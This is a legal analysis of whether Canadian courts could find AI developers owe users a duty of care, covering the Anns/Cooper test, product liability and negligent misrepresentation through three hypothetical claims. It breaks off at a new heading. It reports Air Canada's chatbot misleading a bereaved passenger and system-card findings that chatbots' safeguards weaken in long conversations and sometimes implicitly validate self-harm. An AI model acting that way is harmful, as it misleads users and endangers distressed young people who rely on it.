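# Could Canadian courts recognise a duty of care owed by AI developers to users?

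## How Canadian negligence law decides who owes a duty of care

Negligence is the part of private law that lets people claim compensation for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. In Canada's common-law provinces and territories, which are all except Quebec, the defendant must also have owed the injured person a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of persons. Drivers owe this duty to other people on the road, and doctors owe it to their patients. It is an open question whether a company that builds an AI model owes it to the people who use the model. Judges decide such questions using the Anns/Cooper test, named after two of the cases that shaped it. Parliament may create separate obligations through Bill C-34, an online safety bill that covers AI chatbots.

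No Canadian court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether AI developers owe users a duty of care. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, written soon after a 2024 ruling on an airline's chatbot, the litigator Meghan Bridges called this "the big unanswered question" and thought it only a matter of time before a case raised it. Canadians have since sued, but mostly in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick filed there in June 2026 over the suicide of her daughter Alice, Ridder (2026) reports in *New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter's death*. In *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, McIntyre (2026) counts 41 lawsuits before a federal judge in California over the February 2026 shootings at Tumbler Ridge, B.C. One action over the shootings began in British Columbia.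 Thiele (2026), in *Generative AI not immune from potential legal action*, described it in March among a group of chatbot lawsuits, many of them still undecided. The Ontario Court of Appeal ruled against OpenAI in November, but that decision concerned copyright and the right place to sue, not negligence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*).

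### The parties, and three example claims

Several businesses can be involved when an AI model harms someone. The developer trains the model and releases it, either as its own product or for others to build on. A deployer offers users a service built on someone else's model. The user types questions and reads the answers. A bystander has no dealings with any of them but is harmed by something a user does.

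The little Canadian authority available concerns a business that dealt directly with the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. An airline spokesperson said the chatbot predated generative AI. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed the passenger a duty of care, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* traces that duty to the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer. That reasoning does not extend to a developer further up the supply chain, which has sold the customer nothing.

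A developer could still end up in such a case. Bridges, in National Magazine, described how a customer could sue the deployer, the deployer could bring in the developer as a third party to pass on any loss, and the customer could then add the developer as a defendant. The developer would probably reply that the deployer had trained or tested the system badly. Another lawyer, Kirsten Thompson, compared the dispute to one between an employer and the agency that sent it a troublesome temp. *Care for Chatbots* (Wills, 2024) examines whom an individual could sue, and on what facts, in Canadian and English negligence law.

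This report uses three hypothetical claims as test cases from here on. In each, the defendant is a developer that offers its own chatbot directly to the public, with no separate deployer unless one is mentioned.

- Claim A: a distressed 16-year-old talks to the chatbot for weeks about how he feels, then harms himself. He survives with a lasting injury and sues.
- Claim B: an adult asks the chatbot a tax question, follows the wrong answer and loses $40,000. She suffers no other harm.
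- Claim C: the company's monitoring system flags a user's account for talk of violence. The user later attacks a bystander, who has never used the chatbot, and the bystander sues the company for failing to act.

The kind of loss matters a good deal. Claim A concerns bodily injury, which negligence law has always taken most seriously. Courts are much warier of Claim B, which is for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. Claim C also involves bodily injury, but the bystander complains of nonfeasance, meaning that the company failed to protect her from a danger rather than causing or worsening it.

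### What a claimant has to prove

The Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary of *Nelson (City) v. Marchi* (2021) lists four elements of negligence: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. A defendant breaches its duty by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonable person in its position would have done. vLex's commentary on the case, *Supreme Court Of Canada Clarifies Applicability Of Governmental Policy Immunity*, splits causation in two, since the breach must cause the damage both in fact and in law. Causation in fact normally means that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Causation in law excludes harm that is too remote from the carelessness for the defendant to be fairly held responsible.

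*Marchi* shows that establishing a duty of care is separate from proving the other elements of negligence. After a heavy snowfall in January 2015, crews in Nelson, British Columbia, ploughed the downtown streets and left a bank of snow along the kerb. Taryn Joy Marchi parked, tried to cross the snowbank to the sidewalk and seriously injured her leg. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Cities can be sued over 'operational' decisions resulting in tort claims*, the trial judge dismissed her claim on three grounds. He held that the city owed her no duty, that it had met the standard of care in any event, and that Marchi was the proximate cause of her own injury because she had crossed in sneakers without testing the crust. The Supreme Court found him wrong on all three and ordered a new trial. Nearly seven years after the accident, Marchi had established that the city owed her a duty but still had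 to prove that it had been careless.

An AI developer found to owe a duty of care can still win on the other three elements of negligence. But duty differs from those elements because it is a question of law, and a defendant can often have it decided before anyone gives evidence. On a motion to strike, the judge assumes that the facts in the claim are true and ends the case only if it is plain and obvious that the claim cannot succeed. The first Canadian ruling on a developer's duty may well come on such a motion. If the judge let the claim go ahead, the ruling would establish only that the duty is arguable, not that it exists.

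### From Donoghue v Stevenson to Cooper v Hobart

The modern duty of care dates from *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1932. As Hutchinson and Maisey recount in *Blurred Visions*, May Donoghue found a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer at a cafe in Paisley in 1928. A friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract with the cafe or the manufacturer. The judges held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone their conduct affects so closely and directly that they ought to have that person in mind.

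Lord Atkin's principle could cover relationships that no court had yet considered, but it was too broad to determine which of them should give rise to a duty of care. The law professor Joost Blom writes in *Do We Really Need the Anns Test* that by the 1970s claimants were pressing courts to recognise new kinds of defendant (mainly public authorities), damage (mainly pure economic loss) and duty (mainly duties to take positive steps to protect someone). *Anns v Merton London Borough Council* (1977) involved all three. Leaseholders whose flats had suffered structural damage sued their local council for inspecting the building's foundations badly, or not at all.

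Lord Wilberforce answered with a method for every new situation. The judge should first ask whether the parties were close enough that the defendant should have realised its carelessness would probably harm the claimant. If they were, the defendant owed a prima facie duty, meaning a duty that stands unless something displaces it. The judge should then ask whether there is any reason to cancel that duty or to limit its scope, the people who can rely on it or the damages they can recover. Claims against AI developers are the kind for which he designed the method, because the defendant is of a new kind, claim B seeks pure economic loss, and claim C depends on a duty to take protective steps.

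The Supreme Court of Canada adopted the two stages in *Kamloops v Nielsen* (1984), another dispute about bad foundations, in which a city had discovered the defects in a house but failed to follow up. Justice Bertha Wilson reworded the test slightly, and Blom regards her changes as editorial. The House of Lords later overruled its own decision in *Anns* in *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990). English courts began asking whether a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable", while Australian courts, which had never accepted the two-stage test, considered the salient features of each type of case.

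In *Canadian National Railway v Norsk* (1992), a defendant asked the Supreme Court to follow the English judges in abandoning the test, but both the majority and the dissenters declined. Justice Beverley McLachlin, the future Chief Justice, described the Canadian approach as incremental, because judges would turn to the test only for "new categories of claim". Blom considers that phrase far-reaching, because a court that recognises or rejects a duty does so for a category of claims and has to define the category. A judge who found for the boy in claim A would have to decide whether the new duty protected minors who confide in chatbots, all minors who use them, or everybody who uses a general-purpose model. Much of a developer's exposure would depend on that choice.

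After reviewing the 31 Supreme Court decisions that applied the test, Blom objects that it treats dissimilar duty questions as if they were alike, and that it can divert judges into a long analysis when a more direct approach would work better. The first objection has some force here, because claims A, B and C have little in common beyond the defendant. Even so, Blom thought in 2016 that the Court was unlikely to abandon the test soon, and it has not.

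*Cooper v Hobart* (2001) gave the duty of care test its present form. When Eron Mortgage Corp., a licensed mortgage broker in British Columbia, collapsed in October 1997, about 3,350 investors lost almost $200 million (Investment Executive, *Investors have no financial recourse against regulators*). Mary Francis Cooper sought to bring a class action against Robert Hobart, the province's registrar of mortgage brokers. The investors said he had known for a year that Eron was in trouble before he acted. The issue, according to a Supreme Court of Canada (2001) notice of the hearing, was whether a statutory regulator could owe a duty of care in carrying out its functions. Seven judges dismissed Cooper's appeal on November 16, 2001 (Supreme Court of Canada, *Judgments in Appeals*, 2001).

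In *Cooper v Hobart*, the Supreme Court accepted that a careless registrar might foresee losses to investors. It found no duty of care, however, because the statute that created his office gave him duties to the public as a whole, and his relationship with any individual investor was not close enough. The Court added that policy would have defeated the claim anyway, because a duty would have made taxpayers the insurers of private investments. It presented its approach as an application of *Anns*, but Blom calls it a substantial alteration, and the encyclopedia entry *Cooper v Hobart* describes it as a new standard.

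*Cooper* changed the first stage of the test. Lawyers had never been sure whether Lord Wilberforce's "proximity" meant anything more than foreseeability. *Cooper* made clear that it did, so a claimant who proves that the harm was foreseeable must also prove proximity. Courts now consider policy reasons that arise from the parties' relationship as part of proximity, and all other policy reasons at the second stage. For AI developers, the separate proximity requirement is the most important step in this history, because the harms chatbots can cause are now widely known and foreseeability alone would allow a great many claims.

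### The order of the questions

Writing for a unanimous Court in *Marchi*, Justices Karakatsanis and Martin restated the framework, which judges now apply in a settled order. The legal research company Alexi lists four questions: whether a sufficiently analogous precedent exists, whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the relationship was proximate enough to make a duty just, and whether residual policy reasons count against a duty.

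The judge starts with precedent. If the claim falls within an established category (a type of relationship in which courts have already recognised a duty), or is closely analogous to one, the duty applies without the full test. Marchi won on this basis. The Court had held in 1989 that public authorities owe road users a duty in maintaining highways, and it put a ploughed street with a snowbank in the same category. The city also argued that snow clearing was a "core policy" decision, immune from negligence claims, but the Court rejected this. A private developer could not raise that defence because it protects only public authorities.

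Claimants against developers have an incentive to argue for an established category, such as the duty that manufacturers owe to consumers, because the court then does not consider residual policy afresh. For the same reason, the Supreme Court warned judges in *Deloitte & Touche v Livent* (2017), a claim against a company's auditors, not to define categories too broadly.

If no category fits, the claimant must show reasonable foreseeability. The question, in the words of *Cooper*, is "was the harm that occurred the reasonably foreseeable consequence of the defendant's act?" (reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Duty of Care* from a later Ontario judgment). The judge considers a type of harm and a class of person. In claim A, the company need not have foreseen what this particular boy would do, only that a distressed young user might come to this sort of harm if the company was careless.

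The judge next considers proximity, a relationship close and direct enough to make it fair to impose a duty. Under *Cooper*, judges consider the parties' expectations, any representations one made to the other, the claimant's reliance, and the property or other interests at stake. For careless statements and services that cause pure economic loss, *Livent* puts proximity before foreseeability, because what a defendant should foresee depends on what it undertook to do. The judge in Claim B would probably follow that order, asking first what the company had offered to do for people with tax questions and then what losses it should have expected.

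If a claimant establishes both foreseeability and proximity, the defendant owes a prima facie duty of care. The judge turns to residual policy considerations only after finding that duty. These are reasons outside the parties' relationship for refusing or limiting a duty. They include a new duty's effect on other legal obligations, the legal system and society at large; whether the law already provides a remedy; and the risk of indeterminate liability, which has no principled limit on its amount, duration or number of claimants.

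The claimant has the ultimate burden of establishing a duty and must show foreseeability and proximity. Once she has done so, the defendant must put forward the policy reasons against a duty, as the Supreme Court explained in *Childs v Desormeaux* (2006), a case about party hosts and a drunk driver. A developer that argues that a duty would bring ruinous liability or chill innovation will therefore have to support that claim.

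A developer may struggle to defeat a duty of care on policy grounds early in a case. In a judgment that Alexi excerpts, the judge repeated a warning from *Haskett v Equifax*, an Ontario appeal about credit-reporting agencies, that courts should be cautious about using second-stage policy to find that no duty exists. He then dismissed the claim at the first stage, without reaching policy. A developer that wants a claim dismissed early has good reason to focus on proximity, as Hobart's lawyers successfully did.

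### Quebec

This framework does not apply in Quebec, where judges decide private disputes under the Civil Code, without a separate duty stage. Article 1457 requires every person to follow the rules of conduct that circumstances, usage or law impose, so as not to injure others. Anyone who fails to do so is liable for the resulting bodily, moral or material injury. The claimant must prove fault, injury and a causal link between them.

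Under Quebec law, the boy in claim A would not have to show proximity. The main questions would be whether the company had behaved as a reasonable developer would and whether its fault caused his injury. In claim B, the purely financial nature of the $40,000 loss would create no special barrier to recovery, but the loss would still have to be a direct consequence of the fault. The bystander in claim C would have to persuade the judge that a reasonable company, knowing what this one knew about the account, would have done more.

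## Duties already recognised for manufacturers and for people who give information

A claimant against an AI developer might avoid the full Anns/Cooper test by relying on one of two established categories of duty. Manufacturers owe a duty to the people who use their products, and those who give information sometimes owe one to people who rely on it. The boy in claim A, who has a bodily injury, would start with the first category, and the woman in claim B, who lost money by following an answer, would start with the second.

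### Making and designing a product

Product liability has been part of negligence law since *Donoghue v Stevenson*, and UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia reference site, describes it as a well-established category in Canada. The claimant must prove that the manufacturer was careless, because Canadian common law does not impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault, on manufacturers of defective products. The Ontario Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2025 in *Price v Smith & Wesson*, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

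Manufacturers must take care in making a product, designing it and warning people about its dangers. Chambers explains that claims about manufacture usually concern an isolated lapse in production, such as using the wrong material. Donoghue's snail was such a lapse. Claim A is not an obvious example, because the boy talked to the same model as everyone else. He could make a claim about manufacture if, for example, the company had sent out an update with a safety filter switched off by mistake.

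His complaint is more likely to be about design. McMillan reports that in *Burr v Tecumseh*, a case about a defective ventilator, the Ontario Court of Appeal required a claimant to show that the design created a substantial risk of foreseeable harm and that there was a safer alternative the manufacturer could afford to make. Judges weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, using seven factors that Justice Granger compiled in *Rentway v Laidlaw*. Alexi's *What's the test for negligent design in product liability cases* adds that they consider only the information the manufacturer had when it distributed the product.

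| Factor in *Rentway* | What the parties might dispute in claim A |
|---|---|
| Usefulness to the public and to the individual user | The chatbot's value to its users generally, and to a distressed teenager |
| Likelihood that the product will cause injury | How often long conversations with distressed users end in harm |
| Availability of a safer design | Age checks, limits on long sessions, referral to a crisis line |
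| Scope for making the product safer while keeping it functional and reasonably priced | Whether those measures would also block harmless conversations |
| The claimant's ability to avoid injury by careful use | Whether a 16-year-old in distress could have stopped |
| The awareness of the danger that one can reasonably attribute to the claimant | What teenagers know about the effects of chatbots |
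| The manufacturer's ability to spread the costs | Whether the company could recover the expense from its customers |

These factors go to breach, so a judge gets to them only after accepting that the manufacturer owed a duty in designing the product.

Ontario's courts have let a design claim proceed against a manufacturer that left out a safety feature. In July 2018 a man with a stolen Smith & Wesson handgun shot 15 people on Danforth Avenue in Toronto, killing two. Victims and their families sued the company for not fitting technology to stop unauthorised people from firing the gun. According to the litigation firm Lenczner Slaght, the Court of Appeal treated the decision to omit the technology as an "overt act" rather than a mere omission. The court certified the negligence claim as a class action in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the company's appeal,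 according to its docket for *Smith & Wesson Corp. v. Samantha Price, et al*. Refusing to hear an appeal does not endorse the ruling below, and the victims still have to prove their case. But the boy in claim A could borrow their argument, because a company that launches a chatbot without an age check has also made a decision about its design.

### Warning people about danger

A manufacturer must warn people about a product's dangers even if the product is carefully designed. In *Lambert v Lastoplex Chemicals* (1972), an engineer was about to coat his basement floor with a fast-drying lacquer sealer. He read three labels saying that the product was flammable and turned down the thermostat to keep the furnace from coming on, but he left the furnace's pilot light burning, and it set off a fire and an explosion. The Supreme Court found the manufacturer liable because none of the labels mentioned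 pilot lights. The manufacturer understood the dangers in more detail than an ordinary buyer could, so a general warning was not enough.

Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but under *Lambert* such a notice may be too general for claim A. It might warn the boy that a date in his history homework could be wrong, but it would not warn him or his parents that weeks of conversation could make his distress worse.

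The manufacturer's duty to warn continues after the sale. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp. et al* (1995), the claimant, Susan Hollis, had received silicone breast implants in 1983. Nobody warned her that they might rupture, and she took up baking, which required vigorous upper-body movement. One implant ruptured. Dow's warnings to doctors in 1976 and 1979 had linked rupture to "abnormal squeezing or trauma", yet between 1976 and 1984 doctors sent the company 78 reports of ruptures with no known cause. In 1985, Dow issued its first warning from which a patient could have learned that she might need to change how she lived.

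Dow argued that it had no duty to warn until it had reached firm conclusions about the unexplained ruptures. The majority found no support for this argument in Canadian law. Justice La Forest thought that Dow should have been concerned precisely because it could not explain the ruptures, and that adding a short update to the package would have been little burden.

This part of *Hollis* could matter a great deal to AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. If a company had received dozens of reports of teenagers coming to harm after long conversations, it could not safely wait for its researchers to work out why before warning users. It could also deliver warnings more easily than Dow, which had to go through surgeons, because a company that runs its own chatbot can show every user a notice at the next login.

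La Forest based the duty on the manufacturer's superior knowledge and on consumers' normal inability to question the manufacturer. A chatbot user can ask the product about its risks, but its answers are a poor substitute for those of staff who have read the incident reports. He also set an especially high standard for medical products because they go into the body. A general-purpose chatbot is not a medical product, but a company that promoted its chatbot for mental-health support would give courts a reason to compare it to one.

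It should not matter that the boy had a free account. In *Bow Valley Husky* (1997), a supplier argued before the Supreme Court that the claimant had known as much as the supplier did about how easily a product burned. Justice McLachlin wrote that manufacturers and suppliers must warn everyone whom a potentially dangerous product may reasonably affect, including people who took no part in the sale. She was in the minority, but the case note *Bow Valley Husky (Bermuda) Ltd v Saint John Shipbuilding Ltd* points out that the majority did not disagree with her on the duty to warn.

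### Is a chatbot a product?

No Canadian court appears to have decided whether an AI model is a product for these purposes, and there is little authority on ordinary software. In the Canadian and American cases that Torkin Manes' *Latent Defects in Software and Potential Liability* reviews, claimants seldom rely on a hidden defect alone and more often use it to show that the seller concealed or misrepresented something.

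The most helpful Canadian ruling for claimants concerns social media. In March 2024 the Toronto District School Board sued the owners of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok for $1.6 billion, alleging that they had designed addictive platforms that harmed students and left schools to bear the cost. Cassels' *Ontario Court Swipes Right on Toronto School Board's Product Liability* (2025) describes the negligence claim as largely a product liability action. The companies moved to strike the claim, arguing that they might owe a duty to students who used the platforms but had no comparable relationship with the Board. Justice Leiper refused to strike it because she read earlier cases as showing that a manufacturer's duty could extend beyond a product's direct users to others within its sphere of influence.

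That is encouraging for the boy in claim A, who was a direct user. But the judge was deciding a motion to strike, so she or he did not have to make a final ruling on whether a platform is a product. Cassels expected an appeal, but there appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

There are good arguments for treating a chatbot the same way. Much like a manufacturer, the developer chooses a model's features in advance, trains it, and releases one version to a great many people. The developer could answer that it supplies a service, because the user never receives a copy of the model, which the company runs on its own computers and can change overnight. This answer would not defeat the claim, since people who provide services can owe duties too. But the boy could not then rely on the manufacturers' category, and would have to find another or go through the full Anns/Cooper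 test.

The developer might prefer to describe the chatbot's replies as speech, since only words reached the boy. The law on careless statements developed through claims by people who could show that the speaker expected them to rely on what he said. The school board's claim suggests a way around this, because the board objects mainly to the platforms' addictive features rather than the content of particular posts. The boy could likewise complain that the company built a chatbot that remembered his troubles, agreed with him and kept him talking, without basing his case on any single reply.

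Whether a court calls a chatbot a product matters less in Canada than in the European Union or the United States, where a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. A Canadian claimant must prove carelessness either way. A judge hearing a motion to strike would probably let the product claim go ahead, given the school board ruling. The result at trial is harder to predict, and might depend on whether the evidence showed that the harm came from the chatbot's design or from a particular response.

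### Whether claim A fits the category

Even if a chatbot is a product, the developer could object that claim A stretches the manufacturers' category too far. A decomposing snail in ginger beer can make anyone who drinks it ill, but a chatbot affects people through conversation, and the boy injured himself. If the category covers every manufacturer and every consumer, a judge could apply it to a new technology without asking whether the relationship was close enough or whether a duty would be good policy. In *Livent*, the Supreme Court warned against broad categories to prevent this.

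The boy would reply that physical injury to a consumer is the core case of product liability. Bennett Jones' *Class Actions Looking Forward 2022* describes the category that the first judge in *Price* used, in which manufacturers owe a duty to people injured because of a design defect. That description doesn't specify how the defect must cause the injury. Lenczner Slaght reports that the appeal court added that reasonably foreseeable bodily harm from an overt act will generally establish proximity. The boy would still have to show that the harm was foreseeable, which the claimant in *Rankin's Garage* (2018), a Supreme Court case about a stolen car, failed to do.

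The reply is convincing about the kind of harm but less convincing about how the harm occurred. No Canadian decision on defective goods seems to involve a product that talked to the person it injured. A cautious judge might call the claim analogous to the product cases and still apply the full test.

That is roughly what happened in the two recent Ontario cases. The Court of Appeal in *Price* went on to consider proximity and policy. Goodmans' *Court Declines to Rule Out Duty of Care* reports that in the school board's case, the companies argued that no court had previously recognised the duty, and Justice Leiper considered proximity, foreseeability and policy in turn. Both claims survived, but describing them as product claims did not let the claimants avoid the longer argument. The boy's lawyers would be wise to plead the established category and the full test in the alternative. The product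 cases would help them either way, because a judge assessing proximity would want to know which existing relationships most resemble this one.

### Can a deployer pass on the warning?

Suppose now that the boy had used a study app that another business had built on the developer's model. The developer might argue that it had warned the app company and so did not need to warn him. That argument relies on the learned intermediary rule, which *Hollis* treats as an exception to the manufacturer's general duty to warn the consumer directly. The rule applies to highly technical products meant for use only under expert supervision, and to products whose users will not realistically receive a direct warning. A surgeon obtains an implant from the manufacturer and reads the packaging, so Dow was entitled to warn Hollis's surgeon instead of her.

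Dow still lost, because it had not told the surgeon enough. The rule protects a manufacturer only if the intermediary's knowledge of the risks approximates its own. Dow also could not escape liability by suggesting that the surgeon would not have passed on a proper warning. In *Petitioner's Motion for Judicial Notice*, Esfandiari, Alarcon and Wisner (2022) put *Hollis* before California's Supreme Court in a dispute with the maker of a medical product.

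The study app would fit the rule in one respect, since its users may never see anything the developer has written. But the app company is otherwise a poor match for the surgeon. A surgeon knows the patient and decides whether the implant suits her, but nobody at the app company reads each reply before the boy does. The company may also know much less than the developer about how the model behaves with distressed teenagers, particularly if the developer has kept its test results private. The rule would better suit a hospital system in which a doctor checked the model's advice before giving any of it to a patient. In claims A and B as they stand, the developer deals directly with the user, so there is no intermediary to warn.

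The boy could sue the app company that deployed the AI as well as the developer, because Canadian courts have extended the duty of care to almost everyone in a product's supply and distribution chain, as Mondaq notes in a comparative guide.

### Careless information and Moffatt v. Air Canada

Someone who carelessly gives false information may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took the five elements from *Queen v Cognos*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision:

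1. The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
2. The defendant made a statement that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused the claimant a loss.

A claimant who sues for negligent misrepresentation must still prove a duty of care. Under *Cognos*, that duty requires a "special relationship" between the parties. In disputed cases, courts now follow *Livent* and look at what the defendant undertook to do and whether the claimant relied on it. Some relationships are familiar enough for a judge to find the duty quickly, as the tribunal did in one sentence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

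Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which said that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought flights there and back for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not grant the reduction.

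Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it appeared on a static page or in a chat window.

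Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because their relationship was that of a service provider and a consumer, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Although another page of the website was correct, customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another, so Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. Air Canada also pointed to contractual terms in its tariff but did not produce them, so that defence failed for lack of evidence.

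The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (It seems to have been $10 short. The two fares come to $1,640.36, but the calculation uses $1,630.36.)

The case attracted attention out of proportion to the sum involved. A post on Barry Sookman's blog called it a milestone, but also an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In a message to a discussion list for private-law scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the case as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many more disputes like it.

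Hedley's caution seems right. Small-claims decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions without applying the Anns/Cooper test. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and no developer was there to explain what it had promised the airline or what it could have expected. *Moffatt* is useful against a business that tries to disown its chatbot's statements. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public, as in claims A and B, would find it equally hard to argue that the chatbot was a separate entity. But even if the statements are attributed to the company, the claimant must still show that it owed her a duty of care in making them.

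### Applying the information cases

The law of misrepresentation would be of limited use to the boy in claim A. He might be able to identify a false statement he relied on, such as that his symptoms did not call for a doctor. But if his real complaint is that weeks of sympathetic conversation deepened his distress, it will be hard to identify any false statement. He has a stronger case on design and warnings.

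The product cases offer almost no help to the woman in claim B. Mondaq's *Restrictions on Liability for Pure Economic Loss* explains that, in a class action over BMW cars, the court limited negligence claims for pure economic loss from defective goods to the cost of repairs that avert a real and substantial danger to people or other property. The court also rejected a claim for failure to warn. A wrong tax answer puts nobody in physical danger, and there is nothing to repair.

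She would therefore rely on negligent misrepresentation. The answer was false and cost her $40,000, but duty and reasonable reliance are harder to establish than they were for Moffatt. Air Canada was describing its own refund policy, which it had written and could easily check, to a customer about to buy a ticket. The developer in claim B was answering a tax-law question on a service people also use for recipes and poems. It never chose tax as a subject, and it might argue that she could have consulted an accountant.

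The developer would probably also put its terms of use in evidence, and these may tell users not to rely on the chatbot for financial advice. Rivers never had to consider such a term in *Moffatt* because Air Canada did not file its tariff. Replying to Hedley's message, Low asked whether the airline's conditions would have survived scrutiny against a consumer. *Moffatt* does not answer that question.

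For these reasons, she probably could not present her claim as a routine application of an existing duty. Her claim would be stronger if the company had advertised the chatbot as a tax adviser or sold her a subscription for tax advice. If the wrong answer had been about the company's own subscription charges, her position would have been almost the same as Moffatt's.

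## Foreseeability: what harm a developer should expect

A claimant who cannot rely on an established category must first prove reasonable foreseeability under the Anns/Cooper test. *Price* suggests that the boy in claim A might have to prove it even within the manufacturers' category. Most injured claimants do so without much trouble, but in 2018 one lost at the Supreme Court of Canada because he had too little evidence of what the defendant should have expected.

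### The stolen car in Rankin's Garage

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018) arose from a car theft in the village of Paisley, Ontario, in July 2006. J., who was 15, and his friend C., who was 16, had been drinking and smoking marijuana at C.'s mother's home. After midnight they walked around the village looking for valuables in unlocked cars. Behind Rankin's garage they found an unlocked Toyota Camry with its keys in the ashtray. C. had never driven on a road, but he took the car to pick up a friend in a nearby town and told J. to get in. They crashed on the highway, and J. suffered a catastrophic brain injury.

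A jury held the garage 37% responsible, C.'s mother 30%, C. 23% and J. 10%. The Ontario Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the garage owed J. a duty of care. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven to two.

Writing for the majority, Justice Karakatsanis accepted that the garage should have foreseen a theft. But J. was suing over a brain injury, so he had to show that the garage should have foreseen someone getting hurt. That required some evidence that a thief might drive dangerously. Witnesses said that the garage habitually left keys in unlocked cars, that somebody had taken one for a joyride about ten years earlier, and that thefts were common in the area. None of them said teenagers were responsible. J.'s father thought the variety store across the street was a youth hangout, but he had been there only once before the accident. The Court of Appeal had relied on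 common sense about minors and joyriding, which Karakatsanis considered speculation.

She contrasted the case with two earlier ones. In *Cairns*, a car dealership knew that young people without driving experience had probably stolen its keys. They came back for the cars, and one of them killed a pedestrian. In *Holian*, boys took insecticide from a grain company's unlocked shed to use as stink bombs, and the company's employees knew that children used the area as a shortcut. Each defendant knew a fact that connected its carelessness to an injury.

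Under *Rankin's Garage*, the judge asks what someone in the defendant's position ought to have foreseen, without the benefit of hindsight. The claimant must offer evidence that this type of harm, to this class of person, was reasonably foreseeable. Showing that the harm was possible is not enough, because any harm that has happened was possible. The claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted who would cause the injury or exactly how it would happen.

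Justice Brown, dissenting with Justice Gascon, regarded foreseeability as a low threshold. He thought minors were no less likely than anyone else to steal a car, and that it was unrealistic to say Rankin should have foreseen a theft but not a theft by a teenager. He would also have treated foreseeable physical injury as an established category of duty, but the majority considered that far too broad. Brown's point about teenagers is hard to answer, but the majority's approach binds lower courts. A claimant suing an AI developer will therefore probably need evidence that the harm was foreseeable, even when the risk seems obvious.

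### What developers have published about their own products

Much of that evidence is public. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. That is close to the boy's complaint in claim A, and it supplies the kind of link between carelessness and injury that J. could not prove.

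Developers also publish system cards, reports on a model's testing and safety that usually accompany its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in which another AI model plays the user. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations (±14 percentage points). Those tests used no system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. With the prompt from Anthropic's website, the figure for long conversations rose to 94%.

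The single-message and long-conversation tests use different measures, so conversation length alone may not explain the gap. But Anthropic also found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, in replies that otherwise discouraged self-harm and recommended human support. The company encourages businesses that build on its models to add comparable safeguards, so it should expect that some will not. That would help the boy's case if he had used another company's study app.

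OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically not clear from any single message but may be clear from the whole conversation. Separate tests for users under 18 cover risks including self-harm and emotional reliance, and the new model outperformed its predecessor on all of them. Those results would help OpenAI argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the tests would make it hard for the company to deny that it had foreseen harm to distressed teenagers.

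These tests do not show how often harm occurs in practice. Developers make them difficult on purpose, and OpenAI warns that its error rates do not represent ordinary use.

A developer that publishes nothing would not necessarily be safer, because the test is objective and a judge could consider what a reasonable developer would have learned from competitors' reports and public research. In *Designing Safer AI Chatbots*, a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Hayes cites surveys in which a third of American teenagers would rather confide in an AI companion than in a person, and two-thirds of British children use chatbots for emotional advice. She also cites a Canadian survey in which more than 70% of respondents were concerned about every major category of chatbot risk, including encouragement of self-harm. Public concern does not prove that chatbots cause harm, but a company would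 struggle to argue that nobody in its position could have foreseen the danger.

### From a percentage to a number of people

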